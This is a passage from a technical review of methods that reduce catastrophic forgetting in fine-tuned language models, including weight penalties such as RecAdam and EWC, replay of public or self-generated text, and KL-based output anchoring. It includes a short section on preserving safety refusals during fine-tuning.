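α is the learning rate and η is a multiplier that lets the step size change during training. For BERT-base, Chen and colleagues set α to 0.00002 and γ to 5,000.

The formula as printed can't be what they ran. With η near 1 and λ near 0, a weight 0.01 above its pretrained value would land about 50 below it after a single step. The likely explanation is that the learning rate also multiplies the penalty. Each early step would then close

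5,000 × 0.00002 = 10%

of the gap between a weight and its pretrained value.

This would explain why Chen and colleagues got slightly better scores when they started RecAdam from random weights than when they started from the pretrained ones, with an average of 78.7 against 78.3 on the four smallest tasks. They suggest that a random start gives the model a larger space to search. But if each step closes 10% of the gap to the pretrained weights, only 1% of it remains after 44 steps at the full learning rate. The smallest t₀ they tried was 100, so the penalty would have largely restored the pretrained weights before the target task had much influence on training. Their plot fits this account, since the distance from the pretrained weights drops sharply in the first steps.

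On the same assumption, the penalty is very strong until it fades. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. When λ reaches 0.5, the penalty's pull balances that movement about 0.0002 from the pretrained value, which is tiny compared with typical BERT weights of a few hundredths. The penalty then fades quickly, with λ rising from 0.5 to 0.99 in 92 steps at the slowest rate tested (k = 0.05) and in about 5 at the fastest (k = 1).

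RecAdam would therefore act much like holding the model at its pretrained weights for a few hundred steps and then fine-tuning as usual. Comparing it with that simpler procedure would show whether the penalty contributes anything.

### What RecAdam's results show

Chen and colleagues tested RecAdam on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests. They ran each setting five times and took the median:

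| Model | Tasks | Fine-tuning | RecAdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | All eight | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| BERT-base | Four with over 10,000 training examples | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| BERT-base | Four with under 10,000 | 77.0 | 78.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | All eight | 89.5 | 90.2 |

With RecAdam, BERT-base slightly exceeded the published average of 84.1 for BERT-large, which has about three times as many weights. Most of the gain came from the small tasks, where there is less target data to correct a bad start. The largest gain was on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. BERT-base's score on it rose from 71.1 to 74.4.

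Part of the improvement may come from tuning. Chen and colleagues picked the best of 20 combinations of t₀ and k, while plain fine-tuning used standard settings. The scores also come from the development sets, which researchers normally use to choose settings. RTE's development set has only 277 questions, so the gain of 3.3 points is about nine more correct answers.

All of these scores measure performance on the target task. A model can do better on a small target task without remembering more of its source task, and the only evidence on forgetting is weight distance, which is a poor guide. Chen and colleagues could have tested forgetting directly by measuring how well the fine-tuned models still predicted missing words in English Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pretraining text.

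Another reason for doubt is that the schedule has faded out the penalty by the end of training. In the worked example, joint training keeps most of its benefit after the source loss is dropped, but the uniform penalty keeps none after it fades. The penalty holds a and b equal while it is active, and afterwards they move together to the same point as in plain fine-tuning.

Real networks are less symmetrical, so RecAdam might retain something that plain fine-tuning loses. Even so, someone who wants to preserve source abilities should keep the penalty on until the end of training.

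### EWC and replay on biomedical text

Arumae and colleagues compared EWC with other methods while training RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on about 4 billion tokens of biomedical articles. Unlike most users, they had about 18 billion tokens of general text similar to the model's original data.

They measured the result by fine-tuning each model on a set of general tasks and a set of biomedical ones. The scores therefore show how useful each model was as a starting point for further training, but don't directly measure the knowledge it had retained.

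| Method | General tasks | Biomedical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| Biomedical training, no protection | 84.4 | 75.7 |
| Joint training on all the general text | 86.2 | 75.4 |
| Replay of a small sample | 86.0 | 77.2 |
| Lower learning rates in earlier layers | 87.7 | 74.4 |
| EWC | 87.9 | 77.3 |

EWC prevented about 90% of the drop on general tasks, compared with about 40% for replay, and did as well as replay on the biomedical tasks. When Arumae and colleagues changed how they chose the sample for the Fisher values, EWC's general score rose to 88.0 but its biomedical score fell to 75.9. Most of that fall came from a single question-answering test, so small differences in the biomedical scores mean little.

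However, the comparison isn't a fair test of replay. The replay run apparently used only 0.1% of the general text, mixed in proportion to its size, so replay made up less than 1% of the training data. That is far below the 10 to 20% that suits training on billions of tokens.

The joint training result is also odd because the model lost 2.1 points on general tasks even though general text made up about 80% of its training data. Some of the damage probably came from restarting training at a higher learning rate, which replay doesn't repair. A weight penalty limits this damage because it resists any large change to the weights, whatever the cause. A low learning rate also limits it. The model trained that way did almost as well as EWC on general tasks and needed no source data, but its biomedical score was slightly below the original model's.

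The results with EWC were sensitive to the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty prevented almost all the deterioration on general tasks, but the models learned the biomedical material poorly. EWC also gave less protection after a second round of training. When Arumae and colleagues then trained the models on 659 million tokens of clinical notes, the general score was 87.0 with EWC, 84.5 with replay and 83.0 with no protection.

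One of their runs bears on RecAdam's assumption. They removed the Fisher values from EWC, which leaves a uniform penalty. Biomedical scores fell by an average of 3.7%, and this version had the worst results of any model on two of the tasks. They conclude that treating all weights equally generalises poorly.

That conclusion agrees with the worked example, but the run may have gone wrong. Arumae and colleagues report that the final weights had a cosine similarity of less than 0.2 to the original weights, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. A penalty on moving away from the original weights should keep the similarity high. Fisher values are usually very small, so removing them makes the penalty far stronger unless the user scales it down. A penalty that is too strong can make training unstable.

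### Movement penalties in small networks

Uniform penalties have done poorly in more recent tests. In the two-task test by Kumar and colleagues mentioned earlier, penalties on weight changes left accuracy on the old task, recognising clothing, at about 18%, compared with 16.7% with no protection. Replaying real clothing images kept it at 86.6%. All the methods learned the new task almost perfectly.

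Kumar and colleagues explain that small changes to the weights can still change the outputs a lot, because the outputs depend on the weights in a highly non-linear way. Still, a stronger penalty would presumably have led to better performance on the old task and worse performance on the new one, so we can learn little about the tradeoff from results at a single penalty strength.

They tested that tradeoff in a second artificial task, a network of 4,810 weights with ten known skills to preserve. Across a range of penalty strengths, L2-SP reached 83 to 87% accuracy on the target task, while accuracy on the worst-affected skill fell by 41 to 65 percentage points. Holding the network's outputs steady on random inputs reduced that fall to 22 to 37 points, but target accuracy was slightly lower, at 81 to 84%.

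Kumar and colleagues also tried CPO, a 2026 method that penalises further movement of the weights that have already moved most. CPO was designed for a sequence of tasks, so they split each single-task run into three parts. On the smallest model, its worst drop was 23%, the smallest among the standard methods that learned navigation well. On the largest model, it lost 64.7% on one benchmark after training on medical images, which was worse than plain reinforcement learning. CPO measures movement from the end of the previous part of training, so it doesn't pull the weights back to their pretrained values.

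### EWC on models of images and text

EWC failed to prevent severe forgetting in the same study's Qwen3-VL runs. Kumar and colleagues added it to GSPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and estimated the Fisher values from a curated set of real images and text. After they trained the 4-billion-weight model on medical images, its score on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, fell from 64.4 to 3.8.

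That run isn't typical. The full scores allow a comparison of EWC with plain GSPO in all nine combinations of model and task:

| Model size | Target task | Worst change, GSPO | Worst change, with EWC | Target score, GSPO | Target score, with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Navigation | −27.9% | −17.0% | 78.7 | 51.1 |
| 2 billion | Medical images | −49.9% | −0.2% | 99.0 | 84.5 |
| 2 billion | Puzzles | −39.8% | −25.8% | 87.0 | 88.2 |
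| 4 billion | Navigation | −3.4% | −0.7% | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| 4 billion | Medical images | −36.0% | −94.1% | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| 4 billion | Puzzles | −38.9% | −66.6% | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| 8 billion | Navigation | −22.6% | −17.1% | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| 8 billion | Medical images | −53.2% | −10.8% | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| 8 billion | Puzzles | −38.9% | −31.5% | 95.0 | 94.5 |

EWC reduced the worst drop in seven of the nine cases. In two of those cases, both on the smallest model, it also made the model learn the target task less well. The best result was on the largest model with medical images, where EWC cut the worst drop from 53.2% to 10.8% and lowered target accuracy by less than a point. But in several of the seven cases the worst drop was still 17% or more, and in the other two cases EWC made it much larger than with no penalty.

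Kumar and colleagues attribute the collapse on DocVQA to the frozen Fisher values. EWC calculates them at the pretrained weights and never updates them, so they can misdirect training once the weights have moved far enough, as in the example with the 3b⁴ term.

Their evidence for this is indirect. They followed the 2-billion-weight model through 600 steps of navigation training and compared an exact penalty on changes in its outputs with a quadratic approximation fixed at the start. Within 120 steps, the weights had left the region where their theory guarantees a good approximation, but at the end the approximation was still only about 5% below the exact penalty. An error that small would not explain a loss of 94%. They also tested an approximation of their own penalty, not EWC's, in a run that didn't collapse. They expect EWC's approximation to be at least as poor, but they didn't measure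 it.

In the collapsed run, the model may have kept much of its DocVQA ability but started giving answers in a form that the scorer rejected. It still answered descriptive questions about charts, which also require reading text in images, as well as before (70.7, compared with 69.8). Reading a sample of its DocVQA answers would settle this. Kumar and colleagues also ran each setting only once, except for navigation on the smallest model, so a repeat might not show the same collapse.

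The strength of the penalty matters too. They tried three values for EWC, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4, and kept the one with the highest target accuracy. They tuned every method this way, which makes the comparison fair but favours weak penalties. A stronger penalty might have protected more of the old abilities with only a small loss of target accuracy. Their values also don't carry over to other implementations, because the right strength depends on how the software scales the Fisher values.

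Someone who tries EWC should therefore test several strengths against a run with no penalty, and check each benchmark separately before choosing one.

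## Replaying substitute text: public corpora and the model's own output

Replay can keep the source loss and compute it on substitute text, whereas a weight penalty replaces the loss with an approximation. The substitute can be public text similar to the original or text that the model generates before fine-tuning.

### Choosing stand-in data

Kotha and Liang replay public data similar to what the model saw in its most recent stage of training. They tested this on the chat and base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They trained the chat version on web navigation demonstrations while replaying OpenHermes or UltraChat, two public collections of instructions with answers. They trained the base version on 200 million tokens of Basque while replaying SlimPajama, a cleaned version of a public attempt to recreate the first Llama's pretraining data.

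Web-navigation accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and replay improved it by up to 4.5%. Replaying general instruction data helped more than replaying demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset. Replay also improved performance on a test of common sense in Basque by up to 2%.

These are all gains on the target task. Kotha and Liang measured forgetting only in their small controlled models, where they had the real source text, so the larger runs don't show whether the stand-in data preserved any source abilities.

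It may not have. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared eight public instruction datasets as stand-ins for the undisclosed data behind Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In each run, 17% of the training data was a private set of medical questions and answers, and the other 83% came from one public dataset. These are the scores for four of the eight:

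| Replayed dataset | Knowledge and reasoning | Following instructions | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.7 | 81.0 | 23.3 |
| Evol-Instruct | 45.8 | 82.5 | 22.3 |
| UltraChat | 45.2 | 81.6 | 20.3 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 45.6 | 82.3 | 15.6 |
| GenQA | 43.3 | 80.4 | 15.4 |

With OpenHermes 2.5, the model lost a third of its score on hard mathematics while getting slightly better at following instructions. This experiment used a different model and target task from the web-navigation experiment, but its result is a reason not to judge substitute data by the model's score on the target task.

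The results don't include a run on the medical data alone, so it is unclear whether the public datasets failed to prevent the decline or caused it. They made up 83% of the training data, so they could well have caused it. A short run on the public datasets alone would settle this. Anyone choosing stand-in data can run the same test, and if the source scores fall, the dataset is a poor substitute.

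### Generating the source text from the model

Self-generated replay has three steps:

1. Save a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning.
2. Sample text from the copy, one token at a time.
3. Mix this text into the target training batches.

A language model suits this method unusually well because pretraining has already taught it to produce text like its source data. Marek and colleagues tried the method on the 2-million-weight transformer that had forgotten each of four arithmetic and sorting tasks as it learned the next. Before each new task, they sampled examples of the earlier tasks from a frozen copy of the model. Replaying these samples eliminated the forgetting without storing any real examples.

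The idea is older than language models. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed pseudorehearsal, in which a network records its own outputs for random inputs and then trains on these pairs alongside the new data. *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee et al., 2017) reports that random inputs are enough for tasks as simple as pairing binary patterns, but that nobody had made the technique work on realistic, high-dimensional inputs.

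They trained a second network, the generator, to produce images like those from the old tasks. A frozen copy of the old classifier, which they call the solver, then labels the generated images. The new solver minimises

r · (loss on new examples) + (1 − r) · (loss on generated images, using the old solver's answers)

This is the joint loss from before, with r in place of λ and generated images in place of source data. If the generator reproduced the old images perfectly, the method would match joint training, so its success depends on the generator's quality.

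Shin and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. Replaying generated images almost fully preserved accuracy on the old tasks, while replaying random noise labeled with the old solver's answers did not reduce forgetting. When the model learned handwritten digits and then photographed house numbers, generated images preserved accuracy on the handwritten digits as well as real ones did.

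A language model can generate its own replay data, so it doesn't need a separate generator. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b on five language tasks in turn, with 2,000 examples of each. To create replay data for an old task, they showed the base model two examples and let it write more. The latest fine-tuned model then rewrote the answers, and they used clustering to pick typical examples from different groups.

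These are the average scores on the five tasks at the end of training, measured by how much the model's answers overlap with reference answers:

| Method | Final score |
|---|---|
| No replay | 19.0 |
| Replay of 20 real examples per old task | 49.7 |
| Replay of 200 real examples per old task | 50.3 |
| Replay of 200 generated examples per old task | 52.2 |
| Joint training on all five tasks | 53.1 |

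On the one task ordering where weight penalties were also tested, a uniform penalty scored 29.2 and EWC scored 15.9, compared with 17.7 for no protection and 52.6 for generated replay.

Surprisingly, generated examples did better than real ones. Huang and colleagues found that real questions also worked better with the model's own answers than with real answers, so the benefit seems to come from the answers. A model already produces answers like these, so replaying them doesn't conflict with what it has already learned.

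The method was less successful at preserving general knowledge. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Alpaca-7b, a version of the first Llama trained on 52,000 instructions. Without replay, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on general instructions fell from 21.1% to 8.8%, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 41.0% to 34.1%. Replaying generated examples brought the win rate back to 19.7%, but MMLU accuracy only to 37.1%. Replaying real Alpaca instructions did no better on MMLU. Llama learned most of its knowledge from pretraining text, which neither kind of replay resembled.

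### What to prompt the model with

The prompt determines which of the model's abilities the generated text exercises:

| Prompt | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Only the token that marks the start of a text | Documents similar to pretraining text |
| Only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat | Requests, which the model can then answer |
| A few example tasks | More examples of the same tasks |
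| General requests from a public collection | The original model's answers to them |
| Questions from the target data | The original model's answers to those questions |

Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, tested the start token, which gives the model an otherwise empty context. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model that is poor at mathematics, on about 400,000 worked mathematics problems. Because its pretraining data is public, they could compare generated text with the real thing:

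| Method | Average on old abilities | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Replay of real pretraining text | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| Replay of answers to the target questions | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| Replay of start-token text | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| Uniform weight penalty | 27.3 | 28.4 |

Replaying text that the model had generated from only a start token prevented 79% of the drop in old abilities, while replaying real pretraining text prevented only 20% and halved the gain in mathematics. Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that the real text is too noisy and varied to work well.

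The comparison favours generated text because it uses the best result from several amounts of generated text but tests only one amount of real text. With equal amounts, generated text still did clearly better than real text, scoring 27.4 on old abilities and 26.0 on mathematics.

However, almost 90% of the gap in the table comes from one of the four measures of old abilities, a set of hard reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. Common-sense scores were nearly equal, at 47.0 with generated text and 46.7 with real text. The original model scored 24.4% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, so it had no measurable ability there to lose. The experiment is good evidence that generated text can replace pretraining text, but weak evidence that it is better in general.

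The uniform weight penalty also did much better here than in the tests described earlier, preventing 63% of the drop with a loss of only about one point in mathematics. An easy-to-run baseline like this is therefore worth trying before generating text.

Replaying the original model's answers to the target questions worked poorly because many of those answers were wrong, so the same question appeared in training with two conflicting answers. Shin and colleagues found a related weakness in an earlier method, Learning without Forgetting, which preserves the old network's outputs on the new task's images. A network trained this way on house numbers and then on handwritten digits lost accuracy on house numbers. Using generated house numbers instead of the new images greatly reduced that loss.

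Bansal and Sanghavi also tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They fine-tuned it on 32,000 medical questions:

| Method | Medical average | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.6 | 45.0 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 48.1 | 35.8 | 43.4 |
| Replay of start-token text | 52.5 | 51.7 | 44.4 |

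Replay preserved the model's mathematics performance and raised its medical scores. The paper attributes the medical gain to self-correction. The original model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was rechecking its work, an average of 4.9 times per answer. Fine-tuning alone cut this by about half, to 2.4, but with replay it fell only to 4.2. The text that the model generates from an empty context also often contains the word.

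The science score hardly recovered, though, and the apparent improvement in mathematics over the original model is only about two of AIME's 30 problems.

An ordinary chat model prompted with the start token may not produce conversations. When Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct this way, the first samples were a report of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. These samples are useful for protecting knowledge learned in pretraining, but none of them shows someone asking for help and getting an answer.

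Ding and Wang generate conversations by giving the model the marker that opens a user's turn, so it writes the user's request itself. Marek and colleagues doubted that chat models could do this, because developers usually train them only on the assistant's side of a conversation. Llama-3-70B-Instruct nevertheless produced 100,000 requests, a large share of them involving coding, mathematics and reasoning.

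In the simplest version, the model answered each request once. Replaying these request-answer pairs instead of a public dataset gave an average of 38.8 on four general tests, compared with 39.0 for the original model. That matched Evol-Instruct, the best of the eight public datasets, and kept the hard mathematics score at 23.1.

The full method adds answers from GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and all three models score every answer. This raised the average to 39.2, but the gain is small and the data no longer comes only from the original model. Someone trying to preserve that model can probably skip this step. The requests matter more, and sampling them requires no stored data or knowledge of the original training mix.

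### Next-token loss and KL on replayed text

The model can train on the replay text with the ordinary next-token loss or with a KL penalty, which discourages changes in its predictions at each position, regardless of which token comes next in the text.

Marek and colleagues compared these losses in the experiment where they pretrained a model with 205 million weights on educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) and fine-tuned it on mathematics. The KL penalty gave the least forgetting with both original and self-generated text, though the next-token loss was only slightly behind. Self-generated text worked as well as the original in this experiment.

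The choice mattered much more when they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They used data from OLMo 3, a fully open model, in place of Llama's pretraining data, and measured forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge.

With the KL penalty, both the OLMo data and self-generated text almost completely eliminated forgetting. With the next-token loss, the OLMo data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay.

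A small example shows why. Suppose that after some passage, the original model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each token, and the gradient of the next-token loss for each score is, on average,

new model's probability − how often that token comes next in the replayed text

In text sampled from the original model, the three tokens come next 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. These frequencies match the model's probabilities at the start of fine-tuning, so the gradient is zero for all three. If target training later changes the probabilities, the gradient from the sampled text pushes them back.

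In text from another source, the three tokens might come next 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. The gradient is then 0.3, −0.3 and 0, so from the first step replay trains the model to imitate that text, lowering the first token's score and raising the second's.

For the KL penalty, the gradient is

new model's probability − original model's probability

This starts at zero on any text, because the predictions to preserve are the original model's predictions on that text.

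The same reasoning applies to whole texts. Averaged over text x sampled from the original model,

KL = average of [log p_old(x) − log p_new(x)]

The first term doesn't change during training. The second is the next-token loss, summed over the tokens. On self-generated text, the two losses therefore differ only by a constant and have the same gradient on average. On text from another distribution q, minimising the next-token loss instead moves the model towards q.

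The agreement holds only on average, because each sampled token is treated as the only correct answer. In the example, the gradient is −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if the first token is sampled, and 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9 if the third is. These gradients cancel out over many samples, but a small batch leaves a lot of noise. KL avoids this noise by using all the original probabilities at once, which is how Marek and colleagues explain its advantage on self-generated text.

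They suggest that the OLMo data caused harm because the next-token loss forced Llama to learn a new distribution. Replaying Llama's original data might also have caused some harm, since pretraining text can undo a chat model's instruction training. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but the KL penalty avoids both problems because it preserves the chat model's predictions.

A KL loss requires more storage or compute. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so storing every probability at two bytes would take about 256 gigabytes for a million tokens of replay. It is usually easier to keep the frozen original model in memory and recompute its predictions. If only a LoRA adapter is being trained, this doesn't require a second copy of the model, because switching off the adapter restores the original.

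*InstructReplay* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations. The original model answers general requests before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones at every token of those answers. Each update uses equal numbers of target and replay examples. This design makes sense for a chat model because both the text and the predictions come from the model whose behaviour the user wants to keep.

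KL is therefore the better loss for stand-in data when the weights are accessible, especially with a chat model. Fine-tuning services usually offer only the next-token loss, so the original model's own answers are a safer choice there than public ones.

### Jupiter-N: mixing released and generated data

Jupiter-N shows how these methods fit into the training of a large model. Drayson adapted the 120-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Super to handle Welsh, UK culture and multi-step work in a computer terminal. The training mix included three kinds of replay:

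| Data | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The original model's answers to prompts from UltraChat | 8,200 | 13.3 million |
| The original model's written reasoning | 2,060 | 3.3 million |
| Instruction data that NVIDIA had released | 15,000 | 52.0 million |
| Everything else | 90,900 | 643.2 million |

Replay makes up 22% of the examples but about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal sessions average around 20,000 tokens each. Training used sequences of 2,048 tokens, so if it truncated longer examples, replay's real share of the tokens was closer to 30%.

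The model kept its old abilities on the tests that Drayson reports:

| Test | Original | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), without reasoning | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), with reasoning | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Terminal tasks | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Science questions in Welsh | 54.0 | 72.0 |

The small test sets make the gains on target tasks less certain. The improvement is nine questions out of 50 on the Welsh science test and five tasks out of 55 on the terminal test.

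Drayson did not train the 120-billion-parameter model without replay. The model might have forgotten little even without it, because Drayson trained only a LoRA adapter, made one pass through the data and used a low learning rate.

Trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter version do include that comparison. Fine-tuning lowered the instruction-following score from 88.7 to 86.1 without generated replay, but only to 88.2 with it. The mathematics score fell from 85.8 to 81.7 without replay and to 81.1 with it. Drayson also changed other settings between runs, so these differences can't be attributed to replay alone.

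Instruction following had not fully recovered, which was one reason for adding NVIDIA's released data to the final mix. Combining released and generated data is reasonable when part of the original data is available. The real examples cover what the developer chose to teach, and the generated ones can fill gaps in what was released.

### Rare abilities, copied errors and cost

Generated text, like a random sample of real pretraining text, contains little rare material. Basque makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, so 10,000 documents with the same mix of languages would include only three or four in Basque. Replay does not directly stop fine-tuning from changing the model's behaviour on text missing from the sample.

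Common sampling settings make this worse. Bansal and Sanghavi excluded the least likely tokens at each step, up to 5% of the total probability. This makes the text cleaner but removes some unusual continuations, which training on the next-token loss then makes even less likely.

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) gives some evidence that generated text has a different emphasis from a public corpus. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text it had generated from only a start token, with no target task, it temporarily improved at structured reasoning, mathematics and code. Training on text from a public corpus did as well only on MMLU and a test of truthfulness. The paper attributes the difference to generated text concentrating on what the model is most likely to write. That could help preserve common skills but leave rarer ones vulnerable to forgetting.

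To preserve a rare ability such as Basque, a developer can ask the original model to write in Basque, or use public Basque text with a KL penalty. This requires knowing in advance which abilities to protect. Some researchers avoid this choice by preserving the model's predictions on random tokens, though random inputs did not help the image classifiers of Shin and colleagues.

Generated text also repeats the original model's mistakes. In a single round of fine-tuning, this mostly preserves errors the model would have made anyway. Over many rounds, small errors can accumulate as each model learns from the previous one's output. Shin and colleagues trained a chain of five solvers to recognize handwritten digits, using real images only for the first, but accuracy fell just from 98.8% to 98.6%. Language is far more varied than handwritten digits, so this result is weak evidence of how fast a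 language model would degrade.

One remedy is to filter the generated answers before replaying them. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) scores each answer with the task's own scoring rule, such as exact match, when correct answers are available. Otherwise it uses the average log-probability the model gives its answer, which can't catch mistakes the model is confident about. Filtering by confidence also favours typical answers, so it could worsen the problem of rare abilities.

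Computing rarely limits small runs. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, although generation is slower in practice because the model produces tokens one at a time. Bansal and Sanghavi also found that generated text equal to only 10% of the target examples prevented 68% of the drop in OLMo-1B's old abilities. Increasing the amount to 200% mainly reduced the gain in mathematics.

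Longer runs require more computation. A processor that produces 10,000 tokens a second would take nearly three days to generate the 2.5 billion replay tokens for the legal-text run with 20% replay. Elaborate filtering adds much more computation. Ding and Wang generated nine answers to each of 100,000 requests and had three models score every answer, for a total of 900,000 answers and 2.7 million scores.

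### Refusals and other safety behaviour

A model can keep its knowledge but stop refusing dangerous requests. The Verilog experiment tested only science and general knowledge, and the OLMo-1B and R1-Distill experiments tested reasoning and knowledge, so their good results don't show that start-token replay preserves refusals. There is little reason to expect it to, since the replayed text looks like web pages.

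Drayson did test safety in Jupiter-N, using AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents. The model's completion rate fell from 78.6% to 73.4% without reasoning and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it. Safety didn't get worse on this test, but the original model already completed most of the tasks when it wasn't reasoning. Without a comparison run, we also can't tell whether replay made a difference.

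A more direct approach is to mix in examples made for safety training. Earlier studies found that this reduces the damage from fine-tuning, but it doesn't always work. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning four models on acceptable answers to research requests made them behave worse on requests involving private information. Adding 500 to 4,000 examples from a public safety dataset did not reliably help, and the rate of bad behaviour stayed high even with four times as many safety examples as fine-tuning examples.

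The safety examples in that experiment were generic. They may not have shown the models how to tell an acceptable research request from a harmful request for private data, a distinction that fine-tuning had blurred. If so, more generic examples wouldn't help, but examples of both kinds of request might.

*GR-SAP* (2026) generates safety data from the model itself because developers rarely release the original safety data. It collects the original model's responses to a set of queries and mixes them into the fine-tuning data. For the reasons given above, these responses should disturb the model less than a public dataset written in another style. But if the original model answers a dangerous request, replay reinforces that answer. Huang and colleagues warn that generated examples may contain unsafe content. Removing such answers makes sense, though it changes the aim from only preserving the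 model's safety to also improving it.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples made models reject harmless questions. Replay data for safety should therefore include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process, along with the original model's helpful answers. After fine-tuning, the refusal rate should be measured on both kinds of request, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones.

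## Holding the model's outputs fixed on inputs unrelated to its training data

When replay uses a KL penalty, the replayed text serves only as input, and the penalty keeps the model's predictions on that text close to the original model's. The text therefore may not need to resemble the pretraining data at all.

In the first two-weight example, where the output is a·x + b·y, the outputs at (3, 1) and (2, 5) determine both weights. Holding those two outputs fixed therefore also fixes the output at the source input (1, 0), although neither (3, 1) nor (2, 5) came from the source task. But holding them exactly fixed would also stop the model from learning anything new, so in practice the constraint has to be a penalty that the target loss can partly override.

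Holding the outputs fixed on any practical number of inputs cannot fully constrain billions of weights, so the choice of inputs matters. The target task's inputs are the easiest to get.

### Using the target task's own inputs

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, added new tasks to image classifiers without any of the original images. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the original network on every new image and record the probability it gives to each old label.
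2. Add outputs for the new labels, and train only the weights of those outputs.
3. Train all the weights on the new labels and the recorded probabilities together.

The loss in the last step is

loss on new labels − λ Σ r log q

where r is the recorded probability of an old label, q is the network's current probability for it, and the sum covers all the old labels. Li and Hoiem first take the square root of each probability and rescale the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the less likely labels count for more. Other ways of comparing the outputs worked almost as well.

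If the old network recognised refrigerators and stoves in a photograph labelled only as a kitchen, holding its outputs fixed on that photograph can preserve some of what it learned about them. In Li and Hoiem's tests, this method performed about as well as joint training on the original images. They still regard joint training as the upper limit, because the new images may represent the old task poorly.

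Another group had independently developed a nearly identical method, A-LTM, but concluded that the old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started from networks trained on large datasets and added smaller tasks, while the other group did the reverse. Fine-tuning a language model resembles Li and Hoiem's case in that the new dataset is smaller than the original, but its content is often much narrower too. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022), a survey, predicts that the method will help when the old and new images look alike.

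*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to models that control robots. During training, a frozen copy of the model processes the same images and instructions, and a penalty keeps the model's internal values close to the copy's at every layer.

### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty towards the original model, as InstructGPT's training did. It too uses the target task's inputs. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that these are the wrong inputs for preventing forgetting. They prove that

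change in average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on *old-task* inputs. The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 2,000 tokens, guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 requires a D of 0.00001 nats. But it contains no term for the KL divergence on new-task inputs, which can stand in for D only when the two tasks are close.

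In the same two-weight example, fine-tuning took the model to (2, 1), which broke the source answer, although (1, 2) would have got both answers right. Both solutions give the same output on the target input, so a penalty on changing that output is the same for both. The penalty discourages learning the new answer without favouring the solution that keeps the old one.

Luo and colleagues found that the KL penalty in GRPO did not reduce forgetting and made models worse at learning new tasks. This need not conflict with the correlation that Shenfeld and colleagues reported, because KL divergence can predict forgetting across ordinary training runs even if penalizing it does not reduce forgetting.

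Kumar and colleagues trained two small image-and-text models on medical images. Adding the KL penalty to GRPO reduced the drop on the worst benchmark from 56.6% to 25.6% for InternVL3.5-1B, but increased it from 13.4% to 52.7% for Gemma 4 E2B.

A narrow task's data also contains few inputs that would reveal damage to the model's other abilities. Phan, Yang and colleagues found in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that openly released reasoning models had got worse at core abilities such as perception. A penalty measured only on mathematics problems, for example, could easily miss such a decline.

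### Anchoring the model on random tokens

Content-Free Anchoring (CFA), the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, uses strings of random tokens as anchor inputs, the fixed inputs on which the model should keep answering as it did before. It works as follows:

1. Make 1,280 strings of 2,048 tokens, picking each token at random from the ordinary vocabulary. Leave out special tokens, such as those that mark turns in a chat.
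2. Run the original model over the strings once, and save a summary of its prediction at every position.
3. Remove the original model from the processors' memory.
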